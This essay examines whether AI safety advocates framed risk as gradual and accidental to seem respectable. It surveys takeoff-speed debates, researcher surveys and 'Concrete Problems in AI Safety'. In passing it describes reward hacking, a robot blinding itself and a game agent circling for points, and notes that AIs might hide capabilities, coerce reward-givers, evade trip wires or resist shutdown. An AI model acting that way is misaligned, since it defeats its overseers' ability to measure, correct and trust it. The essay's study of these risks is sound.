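# Respectability and the choice of gradual, accident-style framings in AI safety outreach

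## Takeoff speed, accident framing and the question of motive

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Part of the field deals with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People who work on existential risk worry chiefly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Until about 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, people discussed this worry mostly on blogs and in a few small institutes. From then on, safety advocates, the people and organisations trying to persuade others that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, had to win over two groups that had no obligation to listen: machine-learning researchers, who build the systems, and officials, who might regulate them.

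The idea of a machine outgrowing humanity in a weekend sounds odd to either audience. Some people therefore suspect that advocates presented the danger as gradual and accident-like because this sounded respectable, and came to believe it after some years of talking this way. This suspicion concerns motive and psychology more than computer science. But "gradual" and "accident-like" are different claims about AI, and most of the confusion starts with treating them as one.

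### Fast and slow takeoff

*AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument took place, defines takeoff as the transition from some threshold of capability, often "human-level", to a superintelligence that could control the fate of civilisation. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and gives little warning. A slow takeoff lasts years, and weaker systems transform the economy before the strongest exist. Some writers call these "hard" and "soft" takeoffs.

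The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had the classic argument over takeoff speed on blogs in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts.

Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites the algorithms it thinks with. He compared this to compound interest. If a bond pays a constant sum, the owner's total payments grow linearly, y = m·t. If the owner puts the payments into more bonds, the rate of gain depends on what is already there, dy/dt = m·y, and growth is exponential, y = e^(m·t). He argued that until now, the process making the improvements has stayed much the same. Evolution improved brains and brains improved technology, but these products seldom changed the process that made them. An AI that does AI research would improve the process that produced it. Its progress should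 then either fizzle, because each improvement helps too little in finding the next, or run away ("FOOM"). He thought a smooth climb in between was unlikely because it would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He also expected jumps that need no self-rewriting, such as a slowly improving AI gaining vastly more hardware by seizing poorly defended computers on the internet.

Hanson objected mainly to locality, the idea that one project could leave everybody else behind. He asked readers to imagine a firm called UberTool, which improves its own tools in private until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying this. Engelbart's team built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s, and used its own tools to make better tools. The team impressed the computing world, but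 it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came to dominate an industry. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community. Even twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it only about a millionfold, which he thought was nowhere near enough.

Hanson thought history gave reason to watch for a several-year transition, sometime in the next century, to world growth two or three orders of magnitude faster. Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if takeoff took two years. Hanson replied that if outsiders could see the AI after one year, they might have a year left to destroy it, and Yudkowsky answered that a single project can sometimes keep a secret for two years. Their timescales nearly overlapped, but they disagreed about whether anyone outside the leading project would see the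 takeoff coming and be able to do something about it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for the gradualist side in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds", and proposed a test. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes it in summarising the two men's later debate. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output now doubles about every 25 years, a little under 3 per cent growth a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one takes 100 per cent. In a slow takeoff, the world would therefore spend a while in a very strange economy before reaching an incomprehensible one.

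The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Suppose output stays at 100 for three years and jumps to 200 in the fourth. It has doubled within four years, but only because it doubled within one, so this is a fast takeoff.

Christiano argues that takeoff will probably be gradual because whoever can build a powerful machine could have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and it would still have been very useful. Likewise, he expects an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement before one that is great at it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky replies that some things have a threshold. Chimpanzees have most of what goes into a human brain but can't build spaceships, and there was no slightly worse atomic bomb that destroyed slightly less of a city. He also doubts that intermediate systems would show up in economic output, since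 regulators can keep a good self-driving car off the road and a hostile AI has reason to hide what it can do. Christiano counters that evolution never selected chimps for science or technology, so it left easy improvements unused, whereas companies will adopt any change that makes their product more useful. He still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, so advocates shouldn't be sorted neatly into two camps.

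People measure takeoff speed in different ways. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post that grew out of a 2019 summer programme for AI safety researchers, explains that Bostrom's speeds measure the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. Christiano looks at what happens to the economy on the way. If economic output doubled over four years while AI was still below human level, and AI then went from human level to superintelligence in a month, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition and fast by Bostrom's. An advocate who goes from "fast" to "slow" may therefore have changed only the definition they use.

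Second, a "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with faster ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes researcher Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. Davidson himself considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer. Takeoff speed is also a separate question from when takeoff starts, which the field calls timelines. Someone could expect aSudden jump in capability but not until 2090. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by forecasters whom the public knows as the "AI will be fast" people, makes both kinds of claim: AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years (timelines), and the loop will produce a profound jump in capability (takeoff).

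### What the speeds imply for warning and policy

If takeoff is slow, people will notice that something enormous is under way before it becomes lethal. Researchers can test systems a little below human level and learn from what goes wrong, and governments have time to change their minds. But no one is in charge, and the outcome depends on competition among states and companies. If takeoff is fast, the conventional view on the day transformative AI arrives may still be that it is thirty years away. Researchers then have to work out the theory of how to control it beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever builds the first such system decides nearly everything. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the slower the takeoff one expects, the less effort should go into getting every technical detail right in advance and the more into the capacity to steer governments and companies.

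Gloor (2019), in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, asked for a proper published reply to the gradualists, partly because priorities in AI policy depend on whether takeoff will be gradual. Gloor noted that advocates may have more influence over how a sudden jump goes, but that this advantage would not matter if the jump were improbable enough.

A slow takeoff may still be dangerous. Bostrom thought it should be reasonably safe because humanity would have time to coordinate, but *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* is more pessimistic. It argues that there may be no agreement about the danger until general AI arrives, and that a slow takeoff goes well only if institutions are competent and can coordinate on a large scale.

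This difference in policy gives advocates an innocent reason to talk to officials about gradual change, since officials can do more if takeoff is slow. An advocate who expects a slow takeoff has good reason to approach a ministry, while one who expects a secret project to finish in a month may see little point. Officials would then mostly hear about gradual change even if no advocate had toned down their views.

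### Why an accident framing is a different thing

An accident framing presents AI danger as unintended harm from badly designed systems, on a single scale from small mishaps to catastrophe. It describes the kind of harm to expect, which is a separate question from takeoff speed, or how quickly capability grows. A person can accept or reject the accident framing and expect either a fast or a slow takeoff. All four combinations are coherent, and people have defended some of them at length.

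Yudkowsky's default scenario in 2008 was the one outsiders were most likely to find outlandish, and it was already an accident story as well as a fast one. Researchers with shallow insight, who mean no harm, build an AI that learns to improve itself. It changes itself haphazardly, and its values drift. By the time it is clever enough to change itself safely, whatever values it has ended up with stay fixed forever.

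A fast takeoff could be deliberate, as in an AI version of the UberTool scenario where a team builds a self-improving system to take over the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about this case, and Hanson warned that most people who thought such a plan could succeed would regard announcing it as an act of war.

In a slow accident, power companies might hand more and more of the grid to AI controllers over fifteen years. Engineers fix each fault as it appears, and blackouts become rarer but larger, until one winter a fault that nobody had tested for cuts power to a continent. A slow catastrophe without an accident would only require a government to spend the same fifteen years buying better surveillance and better autonomous weapons, all working as their designers intended, until no opposition can form.

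Some harms are neither laboratory accidents nor attacks. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that very rapid change will force decisions about the rights of digital beings and about who gets the resources of space, much faster than human institutions can manage. A bad settlement of these questions, made in haste, would be one such harm.

Writing about accidents, as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) does, doesn't commit anyone to a view on takeoff speed. Evidence that advocates chose the word "accident" because it sounded respectable is therefore not evidence that they softened their stated views on takeoff, or vice versa.

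Many advocates fear an AI that pursues aims of its own and deceives the people who oversee it, and the accident framing fits this case awkwardly. It is an accident for the designers, who wanted something else, but it looks more like an attack to the victims. Calling it an accident is accurate, but will also lead most listeners to picture a chemical spill. Whether that counts as misleading them depends on what the speaker does next.

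### The hypothesis in four links

The suspicion about motive is really a chain of claims, and each needs the ones before it:

1. Audiences penalise claims they find outlandish.
2. Advocates soften their framing in response.
3. The softer framing wins them a hearing.
4. Advocates come to believe the softer version.

The pressure in the first claim can be called respectability pressure. It is the loss of standing, funding or attention that advocates expect if they say something an audience finds outlandish. They could react to this expected loss even if nobody would have imposed it.

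Accusations that researchers "soften" their views tend to blur four different things. Suppose a researcher privately gives a fast takeoff a 40 per cent chance. She may change her wording, saying "loss of control" instead of "robot takeover" but meaning the same thing. She may change her emphasis, giving a lecture on design faults that leaves takeoff out, though she will answer frankly if someone asks. She may hide her belief, telling a legislator who asks that she doesn't expect anything sudden. Or she may change her belief, so that three years later her honest estimate is 10 per cent. Everyone who speaks in public does the first two. Only hiding a belief is deceptive, though a changed belief may be mistaken. The simplest way to detect hiding is to compare someone's public answer to a direct question with what the same person tells colleagues at about the same time.

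The first link in the argument is that audiences penalise outlandishness. The cleanest evidence for this would come from giving similar people the same argument with and without the part about extinction or sudden superintelligence, and finding that they trust the speaker less when it is included. Lost grants and rejected papers would be some evidence, but researchers may also dismiss a claim because the argument for it is weak, as they should. The first link fails if critics engage with the reasoning and find it wanting, or if the outlandish version does as well as the tame one.

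The best evidence for the second link is a record of intent, such as drafts, private letters, strategy memos or later admissions. It is also suggestive if a speaker is blunt among friends and mild before a committee in the same month, though that alone cannot distinguish a change of emphasis from concealment. It would count against the link if advocates held the mild view in private before they had any audience to please, or if they had another reason for choosing their subject, such as being able to run experiments on accidents in existing systems.

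The third link is a claim about results. Supporting it requires evidence that the softer framing brought more meetings, citations, money or votes than a blunt one would have brought from the same audience. Growth in attention over the years is weak evidence, because AI systems also became far more impressive in those years and would have drawn attention under any framing. The kind of attention matters too. If officials take up the small mishaps and ignore the catastrophe, they are not responding to the message the advocates wanted heard.

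Changes of belief are the hardest changes to attribute to outreach. Showing that outreach caused one would require dated private estimates from before and after it, a larger shift among the people who did most of the persuading, and no new argument or evidence that explains the shift. A shift that came before the outreach would count against the link, as would an equal shift among people who never spoke to an outsider. A field's average view can also move without anyone changing their mind, if newcomers already expect a gradual takeoff. People may also have chosen outreach because they already expected a slow takeoff.

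The whole chain is less likely to hold than any one of its links. Someone who gives each of the four links a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole chain about 24 per cent. Even a proven case of the fourth link would not be evidence about takeoff itself, since a person can come to a true belief for a bad reason.

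## How machine-learning researchers received talk of extinction and superintelligence

In September 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review titled "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". In it he attacked Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, citing a one-question survey. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that collects forecasts about AI, summarises the survey in *Etzioni 2016 survey*. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, asked 193 of its fellows when they thought superintelligence would arrive, and 80 replied. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded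 that few experts saw a threat.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), pointed out that Etzioni had asked about dates and never about danger. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", and now found Etzioni counting him among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell preferred Bostrom's survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who answered it gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". (This figure lumps ordinary bad outcomes together with extinction, so it proves less than they wanted.)

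Etzioni replied on 2 November and apologized for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow in his article who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still held that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data.

In 2016, someone who wrote about superintelligence could expect a prominent researcher to pass on a personal insult in a widely read magazine, which put pressure on such writers to seem respectable. Dafoe and Russell still kept extinction in their reply, defending concern about existential risk by name. They described the risk as an accident in which people deploy an optimisation process more intelligent than those who specified its objectives, and compared the people who study it to engineers who analyse meltdowns in nuclear power stations. They also denied that anyone was calling superintelligence imminent, but this was not a retreat, since Bostrom had already said the same in his book.

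### A field with its own reputation to protect

*Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2016) describes, from inside the field, how researchers received a talk Bostrom gave earlier that year at a large AI conference in Phoenix. Some complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he didn't deserve. Others called for open minds, but Conitzer saw none of them endorse Bostrom's ideas. On a panel after the talk, Etzioni got supportive laughs for remarking that the talk had been blissfully devoid of data, though he immediately acknowledged that the problem made this unavoidable. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said it was as if people had responded to the discovery of DNA's structure by discussing only how to abuse it.

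Conitzer attributed researchers' reaction to the field's history. Early AI researchers promised too much, their methods failed outside toy problems, and funding collapsed in an "AI winter". This happened more than once. Many machine-learning researchers then stopped calling their work "AI", and those who kept the term learned to avoid anything that looked like hype. Safety advocates who worried about sounding outlandish were therefore addressing researchers who had shared that worry for decades.

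Researchers also had technical reasons for doubt. Programs had beaten human champions at chess, but with special-purpose methods that were of little use for other tasks, so researchers concluded that the hard problems lay elsewhere. They thought several necessary components of a superintelligent AI were still missing. Conitzer noted that the field also had reason for humility, since most of it had dismissed the research that led to deep learning until a few stubborn people made it work.

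Bostrom is a philosopher, so it is hard to tell whether the audience disliked the idea or the person presenting it. Some AI researchers held similar views. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, lists David McAllester, who thought machines would inevitably design smarter versions of themselves, which is the core of the intelligence-explosion argument. McAllester had over a hundred publications and was an AAAI fellow, one of the group that Etzioni polled.

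### What researchers answered in surveys

A researcher who laughs along with colleagues at a conference may answer differently on a private questionnaire. Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences, and its questions have hardly changed.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) presented respondents with a fairly mild version of the intelligence-explosion argument. In this version, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, they will speed up further progress in AI, and within five years this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. Respondents picked one of five bands for the chance that this is broadly correct, and the median answer was the middle band, "about even chance" (41 to 60 per cent). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025)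 reports the same median for 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, and Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, described its results as "coming soon" in the organisation's *FAQ* (2025).

The table compares the waves. "Human-level AI" here means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-explosion argument broadly correct (median) | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
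| Dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years of human-level AI (median) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years (median) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years of human-level AI (median) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years (median) | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction (median) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
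| Society should prioritise AI safety research more (share agreeing) | 49% | 68% | 70% |

A researcher could accept the intelligence-explosion argument as worded and still expect a slow takeoff, because the wording also covers a feedback loop that runs for several years. The question about vastly superhuman AI within two years is a closer measure of expected takeoff speed. The median respondent gave this a 10 per cent chance, and a jump within days or months must be less likely still, since it is only one way for the two-year jump to happen. Advocates who told a gradual story were therefore much closer to what this audience already believed than those who predicted a jump within weeks, which the typical listener thought improbable.

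Machine-learning researchers didn't dismiss extinction. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38 per cent of respondents put at least a 10 per cent chance on an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors and heard from 2,778, roughly 15 per cent. Worried people may have been keener to take part, but there are reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. People who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 per cent when asked about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

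Researchers nevertheless had a low opinion of other people's worries. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much people's concerns about future AI risk were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Forty-four per cent answered "to a large extent", and another 11 per cent answered "almost entirely". Respondents may have had the general public in mind. Even so, the field as a whole gave extinction a real probability while attributing much of the concern about AI to confusion, and an advocate could hear the concern dismissed without learning that researchers gave extinction a real probability.

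The growing support for safety research is harder to interpret, because "safety" can mean many things. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), surveyed 524 researchers in 2019, and 68 per cent wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. But their definition was broad enough to include making systems more robust and more obedient to their operators. Compared with the American public, these researchers attached slightly more importance to preventing failures of critical AI systems and significantly less to "value alignment". The two labels overlap a good deal, so part of the difference may come from researchers preferring engineering vocabulary, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

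### What happened in conversation

In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, describes what he learned from between 100 and 200 conversations with other academics. These ranged from brief chats in front of a poster to invited talks, and most were with PhD students.

When he opened with existential risk, people were less likely to take him seriously. Some suspected a "Pascal's mugging", in which someone uses an enormous stake to make up for a tiny probability. Others thought he wanted attention. He got more interest by opening with a technical problem, such as how a powerful system might become uncontrollable or how little anyone understands what happens inside a neural network.

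His technical pitches included bold claims, such as that AI systems will have an incentive to deceive people once they are capable enough to understand that they are in training. Many of the conversations reached extinction, usually after half an hour of discussion. He found that researchers responded much better to "experts are highly uncertain, but there are plausible arguments" than to "we're all going to die". He mostly changed the order of the argument and how confidently he put it.

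Hobbhahn also had some sympathy for the sceptics. When he hears that nuclear power plants or fertiliser will end civilisation, he doubts it, mainly because he can't think of a detailed mechanism. An academic who hears "extinction" before hearing any mechanism is in the same position. Much of the resistance that seems to come from how outlandish the claim sounds may just be the doubt people ordinarily feel about a claim before they hear the argument for it.

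Most of the academics he met thought deliberate harm, such as a state using AI for surveillance, was a much bigger problem than unintended side effects. Many had the intuition that AI is a tool and will do what people want. An advocate who only wanted this audience's approval would have talked about surveillance, which counts somewhat against the idea that advocates chose the accident framing because people would accept it most easily.

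Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive of the researchers Hobbhahn spoke to. He suggests this is because their status depends on their current field, a student has little standing with them, and they have seen enough hype to distrust anyone who promises highly capable AI. He cautions that he spoke to only a handful of professors. But a survey by Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes. Senior researchers may report as much worry as others on a questionnaire and still dismiss a PhD student in person, or the professors Hobbhahn spoke to may have been unusual.

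His listeners also felt pressure to seem respectable. They knew that researchers who moved into AI safety might struggle to publish, and they tended to ignore blog posts but read papers, even ones that hadn't been peer reviewed. Those who agreed that the problem was serious still rarely changed what they worked on.

In a later review of his post, Hobbhahn reported a much warmer reception. By then he was talking less to academics and more to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society. Listeners found it "quite intuitively scary" to be told bluntly that people are building something smarter than themselves without knowing how to control it, though he guessed that fewer than one in ten acted on it. Because both the audience and AI had changed, the review can't show whether academics had become more tolerant. He had already noticed in 2022 that the conversations were getting easier each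 year, partly, he thought, because AI had become good enough for people to picture the danger.

### Which readings researchers liked

Hobbhahn was comparing pitches from memory. In 2022, Vael Gates, who had been interviewing AI researchers about risk, and Collin Burns tried a more systematic comparison. They gave introductory materials on AI safety to 28 researchers, chosen at random from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

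The researchers ranked a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt highest, followed by a recorded talk by Gates and an article by Sam Bowman, then pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Ajeya Cotra's essay ranked lower and Joseph Carlsmith's ranked last, although both are favourites among people already concerned about AI risk. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and for material from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and a focus on existential risk or fear.

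Steinhardt's series scored high for liking and agreement, but this doesn't show that it persuaded anybody of the danger, or that advocates should leave out extinction. The series contains little about AI risk of any kind, and most of that is in part of the last of its four posts. Its main thesis is that AI systems can change in kind as they grow, and many researchers who don't worry about catastrophe could agree with that. An excellent article on an unrelated subject might have scored highest too. Gates and Burns didn't ask their participants how far each reading had changed their minds.

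An author's standing may also affect how readers judge a text, since a claim may seem thoughtful from a respected colleague and speculative from a stranger. One commenter suggested showing people the same texts under different names to separate the effect of the name from that of the text. Gates agreed that status probably mattered, but lacked the money and the access to researchers to test it.

Neither the speaker's standing in AI nor avoidance of existential risk explains the ranking by itself. Gates isn't an AI researcher, and one viewer who skimmed the talk reported that it dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout, yet it came joint second. Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, ranked below it. Gates's talk presented the results of a survey of researchers much like those in the audience, which may have made the subject feel less speculative. It may also have helped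 that Gates was running the study. With 28 participants and seven very different items, the ranking shows only that a frank discussion of extinction didn't automatically come last.

### What a long conversation or a short text changed

In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom were selected from people who had submitted papers to two major conferences. Gates put the alarming arguments to them directly, asking, for instance, what they thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to prevent anyone from shutting them off, and that this is dangerous. Opinions were split. Five to six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work.

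People who remember a friendly interviewer may overstate how much they learned, and there was no comparison group. A "lasting effect" could mean anything from real alarm to a better grasp of an argument the person still rejects. But these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers stopped listening whenever someone raised catastrophe. The interviews were long and one-to-one, so people had time to hear how a catastrophe could happen.

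Researchers who rejected the arguments usually gave reasons. Some expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, and others expected tests to catch faults before release. Both replies assume that there will be time to notice trouble and fix it, which a fast takeoff would rule out. Advocates who leave out that possibility and describe only gradual change may get a politer hearing, but they give up one of the main answers to a common objection and may make a weaker case.

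*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 experts, mostly academics, with a response rate of about 10 per cent. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe.) About 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent thought people generally overstated those risks. Many didn't know basic AI safety vocabulary: 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that self-preservation and gaining control would be useful to AI systems with very different goals.

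The people who knew this term were less likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. The sample also included professional safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their work and were far more worried than everybody else. People who already take the danger seriously also have more reason to read about it, so teaching sceptics the terms might do little to change their views.

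Field also ran an experiment in which each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts: Russell on why AI might pursue the wrong objective, Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Their answers drifted slightly towards concern, but no effect was statistically significant. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text. Answers to a typical statement had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on a five-point scale, so a simple comparison of two such groups has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate penalty or benefit from alarming texts.

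### What researchers objected to

The most consistent complaint is about style of argument. Etzioni's joke was about missing data, Hobbhahn's listeners wanted a technical mechanism, and the readers in the pilot disliked philosophy and speculation. Field quotes Steinhardt's distinction between engineers, who start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse, and philosophers, who think about the limiting case of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that no current system could act out. Most early writing about superintelligence was philosophical in this sense, so researchers could object to its style whatever it concluded.

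Machine-learning researchers were less receptive to arguments that opened with extinction, most clearly in Hobbhahn's account. The surveys make it unlikely that researchers found the possibility itself absurd. Being outsiders probably hurt advocates too, but nobody separated that effect from the effect of style, since the outsiders were often the ones writing philosophy.

There is less evidence that researchers objected to the speed of takeoff than to other parts of the message. Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, did object to it after Bostrom's talk in Phoenix. According to Conitzer, he doubted that the kind of intelligence explosion Bostrom described would happen, and asked what experiments could test the idea. Some of Field's participants complained that the text they read extrapolated naively from trends, which is an objection to forecasts of rapid progress. Hobbhahn wrote that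 most people will think you're crazy, but he was referring to short timelines, not takeoff speed.

In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers to name the most important misunderstandings behind people's worries about AI. Of the 74 who described one, only five (7 per cent) mentioned an expectation of sudden or surprising events. Thirteen said that people underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress, and eleven mentioned the belief that AI will control humans or come into conflict with them. By this measure, talk of suddenness bothered few researchers, though the question was about people's worries in general, and most people who worry about AI may never have heard of takeoff.

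None of these studies isolates the effect of takeoff speed, because none compared researchers' responses to two versions of a text that differed only in how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence.

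## What "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said in 2016 and why

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in June 2016, three months before Etzioni's attack on Bostrom. Six machine-learning researchers wrote it for others in their field, and they described the danger from AI as accidents. If advocates softened their framing for this audience, the paper is a natural place to look for evidence of it.

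Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. John Schulman worked at OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory about six months old. Paul Christiano was at Berkeley, and Jacob Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford. They wrote a research agenda that reviews earlier work on five problems and suggests what to try next. They reported no experiments of their own.

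### What counts as an accident

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that results when people design an AI system badly. The designer had a task in mind, perhaps only vaguely, and the system built for it did something harmful that the designer neither wanted nor expected. A thief hijacking a delivery drone isn't an accident in this sense. The paper lists privacy, fairness, security and deliberate abuse as separate subjects and expresses support for work on them.

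The definition has no upper limit on harm, so it covers both a robot that breaks a vase and a superintelligence that kills everyone while pursuing a badly written goal. This breadth was evidently deliberate, because "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that public discussion of accidents had so far dwelt on "misspecified objective functions in superintelligent agents", the kind of accident Bostrom had written about.

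### Three sources of failure and five problems

Designers train a machine-learning system by adjusting it to score higher on an objective function, a formula that measures how well it is doing. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where this process goes wrong. The designer may write the wrong objective, or may know the right one but be unable to check it often because that would take too much time or money. Or the objective may be fine, but the system learns badly because it has too little data or the wrong data. The paper uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its example throughout.

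| What goes wrong | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no messes |
| Right objective, too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone, because it can't ask about every object |
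| Right objective, poor learning | Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Right objective, poor learning | Distributional shift | Use harsh chemicals from the factory floor in an office |

The problems are harder than the examples make them look. A designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but would then have to foresee everything else the robot might damage. It seems better to penalize any change to the environment, by subtracting points according to how far the room is from its starting state. But the robot then loses points when anybody changes anything, so it has a reason to stop people from moving their chairs. The designer can instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do more damage than one that keeps going.

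For scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests experiments in which a system sees its true score for only some of its attempts, such as a random tenth, and has to find easier-to-get signals that predict it. The cleaning robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" is a good guide to what a person would conclude after a long inspection, and later that visible dirt is a good guide to the answer.

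Distributional shift has the most developed mathematics. Suppose a system learns from inputs x and correct answers y with distribution p₀, and is then used on data with a different distribution p\*. If only the mix of inputs has changed, so that p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x), engineers can correct for it by giving each training example the weight p\*(x)/p₀(x). An input that is three times as common in use as in training then counts three times. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" points out that nobody can test the assumption that only the inputs have changed, so the system may be wrong without anyone noticing. The weights also become very unstable when the two distributions are far apart.

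### Reward hacking worked through

Suppose an office contains ten messes. The designer wants a clean office but cannot measure cleanliness directly, so the designer relies on the robot's camera. At the end of every minute, the robot loses one point for each mess it can see. It can clear one mess a minute.

If the robot cleans as the designer intended, it sees nine messes after the first minute, eight after the second, and so on down to none. It loses 9 + 8 + … + 1 + 0 = 45 points. If it switches off its camera at the start, it sees no messes and loses no points, but all ten messes are still on the floor.

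Better training won't help, because the formula gives the highest score to a blind robot. A robot that learns perfectly will blind itself sooner and more reliably than one that learns badly. It doesn't have to want to cheat, since training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, whether or not the designer intended it.

The obvious fixes can fail too. If the designer rewards the robot for each mess it cleans up, the robot can get more reward by making messes. If the designer notices that a hard-working robot uses a lot of bleach and rewards it for using bleach, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target. Capping the reward doesn't help either, since a robot with its eyes shut still gets the maximum. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats as more promising a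 scoring system that is itself an agent and looks for cases where the robot claims a high score and a human would disagree. It also suggests "trip wires", loopholes that designers leave open on purpose so that an alarm goes off when a system uses one.

Amodei later described a real example in an interview with the career-advice group 80,000 Hours (Wiblin, 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). An AI agent was playing a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a small lagoon full of targets, kept circling in it, and never finished the race.

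"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also describes forms of reward hacking more serious than a broken vase. When a human hands out the reward, according to the paper, an agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get it. A sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trip wire, avoid it, and do something harmful that is less obvious. The section on side effects mentions research on keeping agents from blocking a human who wants to shut them down. These ideas come from the literature on superintelligence, and the paper credits some of them to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. A colleague who read only the introduction would have got a milder picture of the risks than one who read the whole paper.

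### The passage on extreme scenarios

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deals with superintelligence in a few sentences of its introduction. It notes that public discussion has highlighted extreme scenarios, but says that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents" and that invoking them can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision, as noted by some critics". It says that talking about practical issues with modern machine-learning techniques is usually most productive.

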